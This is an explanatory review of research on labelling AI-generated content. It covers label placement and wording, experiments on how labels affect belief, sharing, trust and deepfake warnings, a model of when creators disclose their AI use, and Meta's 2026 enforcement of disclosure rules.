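The Code of Practice requires labels that people can recognise immediately, without tapping anything or paying sustained attention. On a picture or video, the label should go where nothing covers it, such as the top right corner. A video needs the label at the start, again after any advertising break and, where possible, at regular intervals, because viewers may join late or see only a clip. On text, the label should go near the headline or elsewhere at the beginning. Audio without a screen needs a short spoken notice before the deepfake plays. Under the lighter duty for art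 and satire, a film can disclose a deepfake in its opening credits.

Readers are less united on where the notice should go. When Kusters and colleagues asked, 15 people wanted it upfront and 11 wanted it at the bottom, where it wouldn't distract from the article. The researchers always showed it at the bottom, so they collected opinions about placement but couldn't compare its effects. The case for the top is still stronger, because many people never reach the end of an article, and those who do will already have formed a view of it. A few participants suggested a small icon at the top and the full notice at the bottom, which would satisfy most of both groups.

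A visible label can be part of the file or a layer that the platform draws over it. A label in the file remains when someone downloads or screenshots the picture, unless they crop it out. But screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people, can't easily detect text in a picture, and a platform that labels a real photograph by mistake can't recall the copies. A layer is easy to translate, correct and make accessible, but it disappears when the file leaves the platform. The Code's preferred option is a label in the content, but it also allows a layer that appears to be on it. According to PPC Land, the Commission's guidance also calls for the icon to remain visible after resharing and downloading, which a layer alone can't ensure. For deepfakes that are likely to spread, publishers should ideally use both.

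### One line or a paragraph

Extra detail can correct a misunderstanding only if people read it, so a clearer notice can leave fewer people well informed. As a hypothetical example, suppose 90% of viewers read a short label and half of those readers understand it correctly, which means 45% of viewers are informed. If only 40% of viewers read a longer paragraph and 90% of those readers understand it, 36% of viewers are informed.

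The best direct comparison comes from Prajod and colleagues. They recruited 40 people around a research campus and analysed results from 34. Each person read 12 short political and lifestyle articles, which ChatGPT had either lightly edited or largely written. The first four had no notice. For the remaining eight, 16 people saw one-line notices and 18 saw detailed ones. The detailed notices listed the tasks AI had performed, stated that people had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

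After each article, readers rated its fairness, accuracy and lack of bias, which gave a trust score from 3 to 15. They could also spend a token to see the article's source. After every four articles, they said whether they would subscribe to the imaginary outlet that had published them.

| Notice | Average trust in the article | Articles whose source readers checked | Readers who would subscribe |
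|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.26 | 31% | 50% |
| One line | 10.43 | 42% | 44% |
| Detailed | 9.94 | 46% | 28% |

The differences in trust are small. The detailed notice clearly lowered trust only in lifestyle articles, where the average was 9.18, compared with 9.94 without a notice. For political articles, trust was almost identical under all three conditions. The overall fall in subscriptions narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall was significant for largely AI-written articles with detailed notices, but that result is based on four subscribers out of 18 people. Everyone read the articles without notices first, so tiredness or practice may explain part of any change.

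In interviews, people more often said they had checked sources because the topic interested them than because they were suspicious, so more source-checking doesn't necessarily mean more suspicion. A notice that prompts interested readers to look at a source is useful.

Prajod and colleagues suggest that news organisations could favour short notices, partly because long ones may overload readers. But for lightly edited articles, their one-line notice mentioned only editing, while the detailed one also mentioned structuring the content and suggesting fact-checks. Readers of the detailed notice may therefore have trusted the article less because they learned of more AI involvement, not because the notice was longer. A fair test of length would use short and long notices that describe the same tasks.

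Of the 34 people asked, 22 preferred the detailed notice, 11 preferred the single line, and one said it depended on how much AI had done. People liked knowing which steps involved AI and where to report mistakes. But six warned that readers would probably skip a long notice, and some compared this to accepting website cookies without reading the terms. Eight of the 11 who preferred the single line suggested a short notice that readers could open for more detail.

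This preference for detail is consistent with the lower trust scores. People can reasonably want information that makes them trust an article less, just as they want a surveyor's report before buying a house. A publisher that chooses the short notice only because it protects trust puts its own interests ahead of its readers'.

Putting details behind a link is a good compromise provided the visible line is accurate by itself. "AI wrote the first draft" meets that condition, and the link can name the tool and the editor. A label like "AI info" is inadequate because readers have to tap it to learn anything that matters.

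### Showing who did what

A diagram might convey a division of work faster than a paragraph. To find out, Kusters and colleagues asked ten designers and design researchers to sketch ways of showing how people and AI had worked together on a news article. The sessions produced 69 distinct ideas, of which 29 were static, such as stamps and bar charts, and 40 were interactive, such as sliders and pop-ups. The researchers turned four ideas into working prototypes:

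- a short text naming the AI model, what it did and what the journalist did;
- a role-based timeline, with a row of person and robot icons showing who worked at each point;
- a task-based timeline, with an icon for each of five stages of production, a sparkle wherever AI took part, and details on hovering;
- a chatbot with a menu of set questions about the article.

The 32 participants saw each prototype with two mostly human articles and two mostly AI ones. The text was worst at showing the specific steps, and people most often ranked it last. One said it looked like a legal disclaimer. But participants rated the four designs similarly on showing who had contributed what, and seven liked the text's simplicity. The chatbot gave the most in-depth information but was the hardest to understand and took people the longest. Both timelines gave a better overview than the text, and people most often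 ranked the task-based timeline first.

However, the popular role-based timeline exaggerated AI's part in articles that were mostly human work. The odds of readers giving AI a bigger share were about 3.5 to 5 times as high as with the other designs. This is probably because the timeline shows a robot and a person at the same size, however much each contributed, which suggests equal work. One participant said that it gave the impression of a half-and-half split.

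The task-based timeline had the opposite effect on mostly AI articles, making them look more human. The odds of readers seeing a larger human share were about 2.9 times as high as with the text. The evidence for this is weaker, since the 95% confidence interval (0.73 to 11.14) includes 1, which would mean no effect. The mechanism may be similar, because a row of five equal stages gives an editor's final check the same space as writing the whole article.

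Publishers that use such diagrams could size each icon by the amount of work it represents, or add a plain sentence such as "AI wrote nearly all of the text". They should also test whether readers correctly understand how the work was divided, because these participants rated the timelines as clear even though the timelines skewed their answers.

The final Code keeps the draft's optional second layer on what AI changed. Abdallah El Ali, who worked on both of these studies, also helped draft the Code's labelling rules, according to his institute, CWI. The Code therefore isn't independent support for showing such detail.

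### One photograph with three labels

Suppose an estate agent advertises a flat to rent with a photograph of a real, empty room to which AI has added a sofa, a rug and a lamp. The Commission uses a furnished photograph like this as an example of partial modification. Nobody has tested the following three labels on it, so the interpretations given here are predictions based on the research above.

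**"AI-generated"** will lead many people to think that AI made the whole picture and that the flat may not exist. Some will report the post as a scam. Others will guess correctly, but only because they already know that agents often add furniture this way.

People who see the label "AI MODIFIED" can tell there is a real photograph underneath, but they have to guess what changed. A cautious tenant may suspect AI enlarged the room or brightened the view, while a trusting one may assume the agent only adjusted the colours and expect to find the sofa in the picture there.

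The eight-word label "AI added the furniture. The room is real." covers what a tenant is most likely to ask. An agent could check that it works by asking viewers whether the flat exists and whether it comes with a sofa. Because the label is so precise, people will infer that AI changed nothing else and that they are seeing the room as it is. If the AI sofa covers a patch of damp, the label is accurate but still misleads the tenant, so it should link to the original photograph.

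## What labels change in belief, sharing and trust

People can fully understand a label and still believe the item, share it or let it influence them. Researchers have mostly studied this with survey experiments, in which some people see an item with a label and others see it without one. They often report the difference in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a label that lowers belief by 0.14 SD moves the average viewer down to the 44th percentile of those who saw no label, and one that lowers it by 0.34 SD moves them down to about the 37th.

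### Belief in the labelled item

Labels make people believe misleading AI images less. In late 2023, Wittenberg and colleagues showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share or react to the post, did an unrelated task, and then rated their belief in the post's main claim. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 SD, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label saying that the image was made by AI and could mislead lowered belief by 0.34 SD.

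Participants found the AI labels the most helpful for understanding how the image was made, as intended. But they also said every label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the post was true, although an AI-generated image can illustrate a true claim. All the posts were misleading, so a label that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful. The experiments therefore can't show whether judging a post's truth by its label does any harm.

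*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a mid-2024 experiment in which 3,861 British adults saw an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half the participants, the article ended with an AI icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced interest in learning more about the policy. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or general concern about online misinformation.

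The effect is small, but the sample makes it more convincing than most results in this field. Wang and colleagues used a panel recruited from randomly drawn addresses, whereas most other experiments rely on people who sign up to take surveys. The penalty may also fade, since the label did less damage among the half of participants who first read a short text about generative AI and its use in newsrooms. The published figures imply a loss of about 0.24 points without the text and 0.08 with it. At the time, 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure, so the same label might do less damage today if more people are familiar with it.

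### Sharing and other behaviour

Believing a post less doesn't necessarily make people less willing to share it. In the two experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, the plain "AI-Generated" label lowered the stated likelihood of sharing by 0.04 SD in one and 0.07 SD in the other, but neither effect was distinguishable from zero. The three other labels in the first experiment, which didn't mention AI, all discouraged sharing. People share posts for many reasons besides accuracy, such as finding a picture funny even when they know it is fake.

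Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) came closer to real behaviour than studies that ask people what they would do, by measuring demand for a news outlet's newsletter. They gave 2,870 UK adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image, and varied whether the photograph was credited and the AI image labelled. Average demand changed little. However, people who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even if they had seen the real photograph. Labels narrowed this gap modestly but did little to correct wrong guesses about where a picture came from.

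Adena and colleagues conclude that beliefs about the picture drive behaviour. But they did not assign those beliefs at random, so it is also possible that people who already disliked the outlet were quicker to assume it had used AI.

In two experiments with 760 people on imitations of TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili, Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that ambiguous AI labels made people avoid content more than clear labels or no labels did (*The paradox of AI content labeling*). If users skip labelled posts, a platform should therefore check whether they are rejecting AI content or don't understand the label.

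### Persuasion

A label on a written argument seems to have even less effect. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

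Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* explains that the researchers had reason to think people might trust AI less than a human author, or might take it as a sign of technical expertise. Crediting an "expert" AI model could have encouraged the second reaction, so a plain "AI-generated" notice might work differently.

The result is still plausible because readers can weigh an argument for paying athletes without knowing who wrote it. It isn't obviously a failure, since a good argument doesn't get worse when AI writes it, but it suggests that labels may do little to protect voters from mass-produced political persuasion. The British experiment had a similar result, as readers thought the labelled article was less accurate but supported the policy just as much.

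### Deepfakes that viewers know are fake

The case for ignoring the content is much stronger when a confession is faked, because the video is no evidence that anybody confessed. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people can ignore such content. They made their own deepfakes so that no participant could have already seen them. In one, a fictional local official called John Carter appears to admit taking a bribe while somebody secretly films him in a bar.

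The researchers also filmed a real version with an actor. Before watching either version, some participants read a general reminder that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that someone had flagged this video as a deepfake. A control group watched the real version with slot machine noise covering the confession. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning that it was impossible to say. The control group's average was −0.29. These are the averages for the other groups in the second experiment, which had 275 participants:

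| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General reminder | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific warning | 0.62 | 1.29 |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating 2.43 points above the control group's. With the specific warning, the rating was still 0.91 points above the control group's, so the warning removed about 63% of the video's influence. This percentage is approximate because the groups had only 34 to 48 people each. Even people who believed the warning still relied on the video. In the third experiment, people were warned about a deepfake in which a vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. After watching it, they gave an average rating of 1.04 when asked whether somebody had really seen her eating a burger.

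The general reminder lowered guilt ratings about as much as the specific warning, but it didn't make people any more likely to think the deepfake was fake. It also made them doubt the real confession, so it seems to have increased distrust without helping people tell the two videos apart.

Clark and Lewandowsky warn that the task itself may explain some of the result. Carter is fictional, and participants knew little about him beyond what the video showed. Some may have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to judge.

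Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave 1,250 people in the UK a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a politician of being the driver. A specific warning clearly reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but warned viewers still thought him guiltier than did people who had read only the briefing. That isn't entirely irrational, because the warning described the video's content as "likely to be false", which leaves some chance that it was true.

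A label therefore gives weak protection to the person a deepfake depicts. If Carter were real, some voters would still suspect him after reading a clear warning, so removing the video would protect him better.

### A feed with true and false posts

A fair test of a label needs both true and false posts, and both human-made and AI-generated pictures. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, after asking people what they expected labels to do.

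In five online focus groups with 18 people from the United States and the EU, many participants liked the idea of labelling AI images and thought it would help people, especially older relatives, avoid deception. Half said they would think less of an image if it carried a label. Most wanted labels on every AI image because they found it too hard to decide which ones were harmless. Half also worried that whoever controlled the labels would abuse that power.

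Some participants hadn't realised that a real photograph could get an AI label by mistake. After the researchers explained this, many said seeing such errors would make them stop trusting a label. They disagreed about how many errors they could accept, and one would accept none. Overall, the groups still favoured labels.

The experiment took place in April 2025 with 1,354 people from the same regions. Each person saw 24 posts, six of each kind in the table below, and said whether they believed each post's claim. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. For the remaining group, one in three posts was labeled incorrectly, so some AI images had no label and some real photographs had one. The table compares the control group with the other two groups combined.

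| Post | Example of a claim | Effect of labels in the feed |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | A migrant mob stormed a hospital in Birmingham | More people rightly rejected it |
| True claim, AI image | Lady Gaga will appear in the second season of *Wednesday* | Fewer people rightly believed it |
| False claim, human-made image | Someone saw an unknown species in Chernobyl | Fewer people rightly rejected it |
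| True claim, human-made image | Someone tried to save ballots from arson in Vancouver, Washington | No clear change |

The benefit was small. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. To weigh this against the losses, the researchers measured discernment, meaning how well people tell true claims from false ones:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

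*H* is the share of true claims that a person believes, and *F* is the share of false claims they believe. The function *z* converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often has a *d*′ of 0. The average *d*′ was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 in the groups that saw labels. This drop only just reached statistical significance, so the safer conclusion is that the labels did not improve people's judgement.

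People seemed to treat labelled posts as false and, to some extent, unlabelled ones as true. This shortcut couldn't help them in the experiment, because half the AI images came with true claims. The researchers had to write those true captions themselves, since they couldn't find enough suitable posts on fact-checking sites. On a real feed, few news organisations illustrate true stories with realistic AI images, so a label on a dramatic news picture may be a reasonable warning sign. The experiment therefore probably understates how useful labels would be there.

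The result for human-made images is more worrying. Labels elsewhere in the feed apparently made people less suspicious of old photographs with new captions, a common kind of misinformation that would not carry an AI label.

Participants didn't notice that labels had failed to help. They were no less confident in their answers, and 75.7% of those who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms. Even in the group whose labels were all correct, 67.3% thought they had seen unlabeled AI images, and 48.9% thought they had seen labeled human-made images. A platform therefore can't estimate its error rate by asking users whether the labels seem accurate.

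### What people infer from a missing label

The extra belief in false posts with human-made images looks like the implied authenticity effect. Other researchers have tested for this effect directly, with mixed results.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half with real photographs and half with AI-made or AI-altered images. Two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, chosen at random, and a third group saw none. Participants rated whether each event had taken place on a scale from 0 to 100. Labels lowered ratings of labelled images by about 9 points (0.27 SD) and raised ratings of unlabelled images by about 2 points (0.057 SD).

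It matters whether the unlabelled images people believe more are real photographs, because then the label has done some good. Pawelczyk and colleagues looked at real photographs and AI images separately and found a statistically clear rise in belief only for the real photographs. The rise for unlabelled AI images was about half as large and could have been due to chance, but the study was too small to show that the two rises differed.

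These figures allow a rough estimate of how many AI images a platform must label to do more good than harm. If it labels a share *L* of them, the average change in belief across all AI images, in points, is

−9*L* + 2(1 − *L*).

This is negative once *L* exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. At the one-third coverage that Rijsbosch and colleagues found for deepfakes in risky contexts, belief in AI images would fall by about 1.7 points on average. The estimate assumes that the side effect is the same at any level of coverage, which nobody has shown. It also leaves out misleading human-made pictures, which could reverse the result.

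*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments that used political news posts and had 11,044 participants in total. There too, labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

In *It Works When It Works*, Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025) found that labelling some images had an overall effect close to zero on unlabelled AI images. Their analysis suggests that two reactions cancelled each other out. The labels implied that unlabelled images were human-made, but they also made people more suspicious by reminding them that fakes were around. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Altay and Gilardi tested AI labels on news headlines and also found no side effect on unlabelled ones.

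The effect therefore seems real but small, and it may depend on which reaction is stronger. People might mainly become more suspicious when a feed has very few labels, but start to rely on labels when they are common. This is a guess because the published experiments don't vary the share of labeled content enough to test it.

Labelling authentic content as well may counter this effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite an experiment by Pennycook and others in which fact-checking labels also made unlabelled headlines more believable. The effect disappeared when the researchers added "Verified" labels to true headlines, because readers no longer took a missing label to mean that a headline had been checked. A "Human-made" label might do the same for AI images, if a platform could establish who had earned it.

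### When the label is wrong

People generally follow a label even when it is wrong. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, a label made people think that humans had played a smaller part in creating an image, whether or not AI had made it. In Clark and Lewandowsky's table, a false warning similarly lowered the rating of a real confession from 2.18 to 1.29.

In their face study, Mitrevska and colleagues looked for this effect in the electrical activity of viewers' brains. Any label, correct or not, produced a stronger early response, between 200 and 350 milliseconds after the face appeared. This response tends to be stronger when a viewer sees something unexpected. Labels also led people to look at more points on the display, each for a shorter time, without increasing total viewing time.

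Wrong labels also prompted signs of reconsidering, which suggests that participants didn't simply believe the labels. A signal linked to emotional engagement didn't change in any condition.

The choice of faces may explain why wrong labels caused a reaction. Before the laboratory study, the researchers had 169 people rate AI-generated faces online and kept only the faces that people reliably recognised as artificial. Viewers may therefore have had some reason to doubt the label "Made by a human" on such a face. With more convincing faces, they might not have noticed the conflict. The study measured brain activity and eye movements, so it can't show whether a wrong label changed what anybody believed.

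### Why the results differ

The experiments' results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Sanderson and colleagues asked separately who had made an image and whether it was truthful, and labels changed only the answers about who had made it. Pawelczyk and colleagues asked whether the event had taken place. Learning that AI made a realistic picture of a politician being arrested gives readers good reason to doubt that the arrest happened. Policy arguments are different because readers can judge the reasons regardless of who wrote them.

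Factual claims in text fall in between, since readers often can't check them and have to rely on the source. That may be why the label lowered the perceived accuracy of the article on basic income. In an experiment with 433 people, published in the *Journal of Science Communication*, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing AI use made correct science posts less credible. The Debrief reports that it also made false ones more credible, which is the opposite of what a label should do. Other studies of text haven't found this pattern, so it may not hold generally. However, detecting it requires testing both true and false posts, as Lin and Zhang did, and Wittenberg and colleagues tested only misleading ones.

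A label's effect also depends on the setting in which people see it. Someone who sees one labeled post has nothing to compare it with, while someone who sees 24 posts can start to treat the label as a clue. Both situations differ considerably from a real platform, where people scroll quickly and miss many labels. Even in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, some participants said they hadn't noticed the label at first.

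The results may also change over time. The experiments with images date from 2023 to 2025, when many people had little experience of generative AI, and each lasted only minutes. People who see labels every day for months might learn what the labels mean, stop noticing them, or discover that labelled posts are mostly harmless.

### Whether labels are worth having

Sceptics can make a strong case from this evidence. Labels make true posts that use AI images less credible, and may make false posts without AI images more credible. They also penalise honest publishers, who lose trust when they label their content, while propagandists who leave the label off may gain trust. Labels do make people slightly better at rejecting false claims that come with labelled AI images, but people who learn that a video is fake may still partly believe it.

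Defenders of labels can reply that informing people is a goal in itself. Shoppers can want to know where their meat comes from even if the answer doesn't change what they buy. On this view, the finding that labels leave policy arguments as persuasive as before does not count against them, because readers learn who wrote the argument and can still agree with it. Someone who trusts an article less after learning that ChatGPT wrote it may also be making a sensible judgement about how often such articles contain errors.

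The argument that labels inform people works for labels that people interpret correctly. People do learn from labels that AI was involved, and most want to know that. But someone who decides a true claim is false because its illustration is labelled as AI-generated hasn't been well informed, and neither has someone who assumes an unlabelled picture has been verified. The argument therefore supports labels in general but doesn't justify a particular label that regularly misleads people.

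The measured benefits of AI labels are too small to justify presenting the labels as protection against misinformation, as legislators and platforms often do. They are also too small to justify dropping other safeguards, such as fact-checking and removing harmful fakes.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend that platforms teach users that a label means only that content is AI-generated, not that it is false. This is worth trying but may not be enough, because Mitrevska and colleagues cite evidence that the corresponding side effect of fact-checking labels persists even after people hear how the labelling policy works.

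### What to measure before launch

Before launching a label, a platform should measure how it affects discernment, as it should with a score on AI answers. Suppose a platform tests two designs on equal numbers of true and false posts (the figures are invented):

| | True posts believed | False posts believed | Discernment (*d*′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 70% | 30% | 1.05 |
| Design A | 50% | 15% | 1.04 |
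| Design B | 70% | 20% | 1.37 |

Design A halves belief in false posts, which design B doesn't, but only design B improves discernment.

The test should include all four kinds of post that Höltervennhoff and colleagues used, because an overall score can hide a worse result on one of them. The platform should weight the results by how common each kind is among its own posts. Suppose that out of 1,000 false posts, 200 have labelled AI images and 800 have ordinary photographs. If labels lower belief in the first kind by 3 percentage points and raise belief in the second by 1 point, the average viewer will believe six fewer false posts of the first kind and eight more of the second. That is a net increase of two, even though the labels reduce belief in the false posts that carry them.

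The platform should also ask people whether AI was involved, separately from whether the claim is true. A process label succeeds if people judge AI involvement more accurately and their discernment doesn't fall. A harm label should raise discernment.

Platforms can run better tests than university researchers because they can randomly assign real accounts and observe what people share over several weeks. They should include wrong and missing labels at the rates they expect in practice, since a test with perfect labels would miss some of the damage these errors cause. One group must see no labels, because otherwise the platform can compare labelled posts with unlabelled ones but can't tell whether the labels have changed what people think of the unlabelled ones.

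## Getting creators to disclose

Creators usually know more about how they used AI than any detector can reveal, so most labelling systems ask them. But admitting AI use often hurts creators, who can lose trust, likes and income. This loss is known as the disclosure penalty, and creators who say nothing avoid it unless somebody finds out.

### What honesty costs

The broadest evidence on trust comes from *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), which reports 13 preregistered experiments. In every one, people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) puts the total at more than 5,000 participants. Trust fell 16% among students when a professor disclosed using AI for grading, 18% among investors when a firm's advertisements disclosed AI use, and 20% among clients when a graphic designer disclosed it.

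Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy, because people feel that someone who uses AI isn't doing the job the proper way. Trust also fell when the disclosure was worded more gently, such as by saying that AI only proofread the work, and when disclosure was compulsory. A disclosure rule could still help honest creators if it made their competitors disclose too, because nobody would then gain an advantage by staying silent.

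Audiences also respond less to work they know is AI-made. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) analysed TikTok posts after the platform introduced its disclosure policy and ran eight preregistered experiments. According to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, the TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and posts that disclosed AI use received 7–8% fewer likes and about 7% less engagement overall. People also thought creators who used AI had put in 15.6% less effort, and felt 14.5% less connected to them.

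TikTok creators have some choice over which posts they label, so labelled posts may differ from others in ways that affect their popularity. The experiments make the result more convincing, and Sørensen reports similar losses in a Copenhagen Business School study, especially for emotional content. But Zhang, Bandara and colleagues found no significant change in the engagement people reported in their experiment.

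The loss disappeared when the AI tool seemed to require effort, as with Photoshop's Neural Filters. So creators might do better to describe the work that went into an image than to play down the AI's role. This is compatible with Schilke and Reimann's result on gentler wording, since they measured trust and tested different messages.

Creators seem to benefit from AI use that readers may not know about. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used a detector to score 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 for AI writing. Among posts by the same author, each 0.1 increase in score was associated with 1.5% more engagement. Authors who increased their AI use began posting 10.7% more often.

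These authors chose when to use AI, so the figures don't prove it caused the gains. Post features such as length, links and requests for comments accounted for about 92% of the association between AI use and engagement. AI may therefore help mainly by making longer posts easier to write. Either way, an author who sees these figures has little reason to add a label voluntarily.

Creators' best selfish reason to disclose AI use is the risk of being exposed. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use than when the creator disclosed it, so a creator has to weigh a small but certain loss of trust from disclosing against a possible larger loss from being exposed.

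### A model of the creator's choice

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, put this choice into a mathematical model. A platform requires creators to declare AI use and runs a detector to catch those who don't. Whether a creator declares depends on five quantities:

- *v* is the value of the AI-made item to viewers who don't know that AI made it, on a scale where a human-made item is worth 1.
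- *f* is the share of that value left when the item carries an AI label.
- *β* is the chance that the platform detects undeclared AI use.
- *k* is the share of the labelled value left after viewers learn that the creator hid the AI.
- *p* is the platform's penalty for hiding it.

A creator who declares gets *fv* for certain. One who conceals gets *v* if the detector misses the item and *fkv* − *p* if it doesn't, which averages

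*β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*.

The platform's commission takes the same share in both cases and production costs don't change, so neither affects this comparison. Setting the two amounts equal and solving for *f* shows that declaring pays better when

*f* > [(1 − *β*)*v* − *βp*] / [*v*(1 − *βk*)].

Creators whose audiences tolerate AI declare that they use it, while those with more hostile audiences conceal it or work without AI. A higher penalty for concealing it lowers the audience tolerance needed for creators to declare, so more of them do.

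Suppose a video earns $1,000 if viewers think a person made it, and the platform keeps 30%. It costs $500 to make by hand or $100 with AI, and both versions are equally good. This creator's audience values labelled work at 70% of its unlabelled value. Detection (*β* = 0.6), the effect of exposure (*k* = 0.8), the commission and the cost of human work match the values in the paper's figures, and the other numbers are invented.

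| Choice | Calculation | Creator's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Make the video without AI | 700 − 500 | $200 |
| Use AI and declare it | 0.7 × 700 − 100 | $390 |
| Use AI and conceal it, with no penalty | 0.6 × (0.7 × 0.8 × 700) + 0.4 × 700 − 100 | $415 |

On average, the creator gains about $25 more by concealing than by disclosing. The platform catches 60% of undeclared videos, so a penalty of more than $42 per catch would make disclosure more profitable. If it caught only 30%, the penalty would have to exceed $392, more than nine times as much.

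The losses researchers have measured are smaller than the 30% in this example. If a label reduces a creator's engagement by 7%, as on TikTok, concealment benefits them only when the chance of detection is below about 27%, even without a penalty. If the loss is 18%, that threshold rises to about 52%. These results depend on the assumed value of *k*, which nobody has measured on a real platform. They suggest that a modest risk of exposure is enough to make disclosure worthwhile for creators with average audiences, while the risk must be much higher for those with hostile audiences.

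### When a platform gains from requiring disclosure

Wu, Zhang and Mehra also work out which rule earns the platform the most. They compare compulsory disclosure, backed by whatever penalty suits the platform, with no duty to disclose. Without that duty, the platform still labels the AI content its detector finds.

Compulsory disclosure is the better policy only when AI content is moderately good and saves creators a moderate amount of money. The argument is that when AI content is poor or saves little money, requiring disclosure mainly discourages its use without improving the platform enough to make up for it. When AI content is very good, labels and penalties discourage creators from making things that viewers would enjoy.

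The model has no option for voluntary disclosure, but a duty to disclose with no penalty is similar. The best penalty falls to zero once AI is good enough to drive out human work. But according to the paper's profit formulas, the platform would then earn more with no duty, because creators it catches concealing AI use lose viewers' trust, which also reduces the platform's revenue. Voluntary disclosure can therefore suit a creator with a tolerant audience even if it isn't the most profitable rule for the platform.

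In the illustration, the platform gains from enforcement. Suppose creators' audiences are spread evenly from those who see no value in labelled work to those who don't mind the label at all. The penalty that is most profitable for the platform costs a caught creator about $207, and at that level nobody conceals AI use. The platform's average income per video rises from about $218 to $251, while creators' average profit falls from about $390 to $314. The share of creators who work without AI rises from 5% to 43%, so the penalty reduces concealment partly because fewer creators use AI.

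These results are about profit. Viewers' interest in knowing how something was made counts only if it affects what they watch, so the model can't be used to decide whether a law should require disclosure. But it does give regulators a reason not to leave enforcement entirely to platforms, because in the model, when disclosure is compulsory and AI content is valuable enough, a more accurate detector lowers the platform's profit.

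### Meta's December 2026 penalties

Facebook and Instagram penalize creators who don't disclose their use of AI. In August 2026, Instagram began demoting AI-generated influencers that didn't clearly label their accounts, according to *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account* (Bell, 2026). On 2 December, Meta extended the penalties to ordinary posts on both platforms.

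Dupré reports that creators must now label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio. This closes the gap for still images in Instagram's earlier rule. Obviously unreal content and minimally edited images remain exempt. Meta notifies creators when it limits a post's reach, and they can then declare the AI use or request a review.

Creators who repeatedly fail to label their posts face restrictions on their whole profile or Page, according to *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026). Dupré adds that Meta will stop recommending such accounts to new people. Facebook Pages that regularly feature an AI-generated person must also carry the tag "AI-generated Page" or lose reach.

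Letting creators declare late is kind to those who forgot, but it weakens the deterrent. Suppose the creator in the illustration hides the AI use and declares it only when caught, and viewers can't tell a late declaration from a prompt one. The average profit is 0.6 × 490 + 0.4 × 700 − 100 = $474, compared with $390 for declaring at the start. The temporary loss of reach would have to cost the creator more than $140 per detection to remove the advantage of hiding. The loss might be that large for a post about today's news, which few people will want to see next week, but probably not for a recipe video that people keep finding for months.

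The account-level limits matter more because a creator who plans to hide AI use in every post can accept losing one post more easily than losing new followers.

### Honest creators who get flagged

Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Photographers complained in 2024 when Meta wrongly tagged real photographs "Made with AI", and they can now also lose their audience if a similar mistake happens.

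Wu, Zhang and Mehra's model leaves out this harm. Their detector is equally accurate on human and AI work, so at *β* = 0.6 it wrongly flags 40% of human-made videos. They assume an appeal clears all of these videos without any loss to the creator. A real appeal takes time, and people may lose interest in the post before it is resolved.

A photographer who falsely declares AI use to avoid that wait incurs the disclosure penalty, and followers may remember the label. Meta could also treat the declaration as an admission if it later considers whether the account is a repeat offender.

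Even a detector with a low error rate can cause honest people to be treated as repeat offenders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the detector wrongly flags 2% of human-made posts and that three flags trigger an account-level limit. If the errors are independent, an honest person who publishes 100 posts has about a 32% chance of reaching the limit. Meta could prevent most of this by counting only flags that a human reviewer has upheld or that rest on a signed record or watermark, and by removing overturned flags from the account's history.

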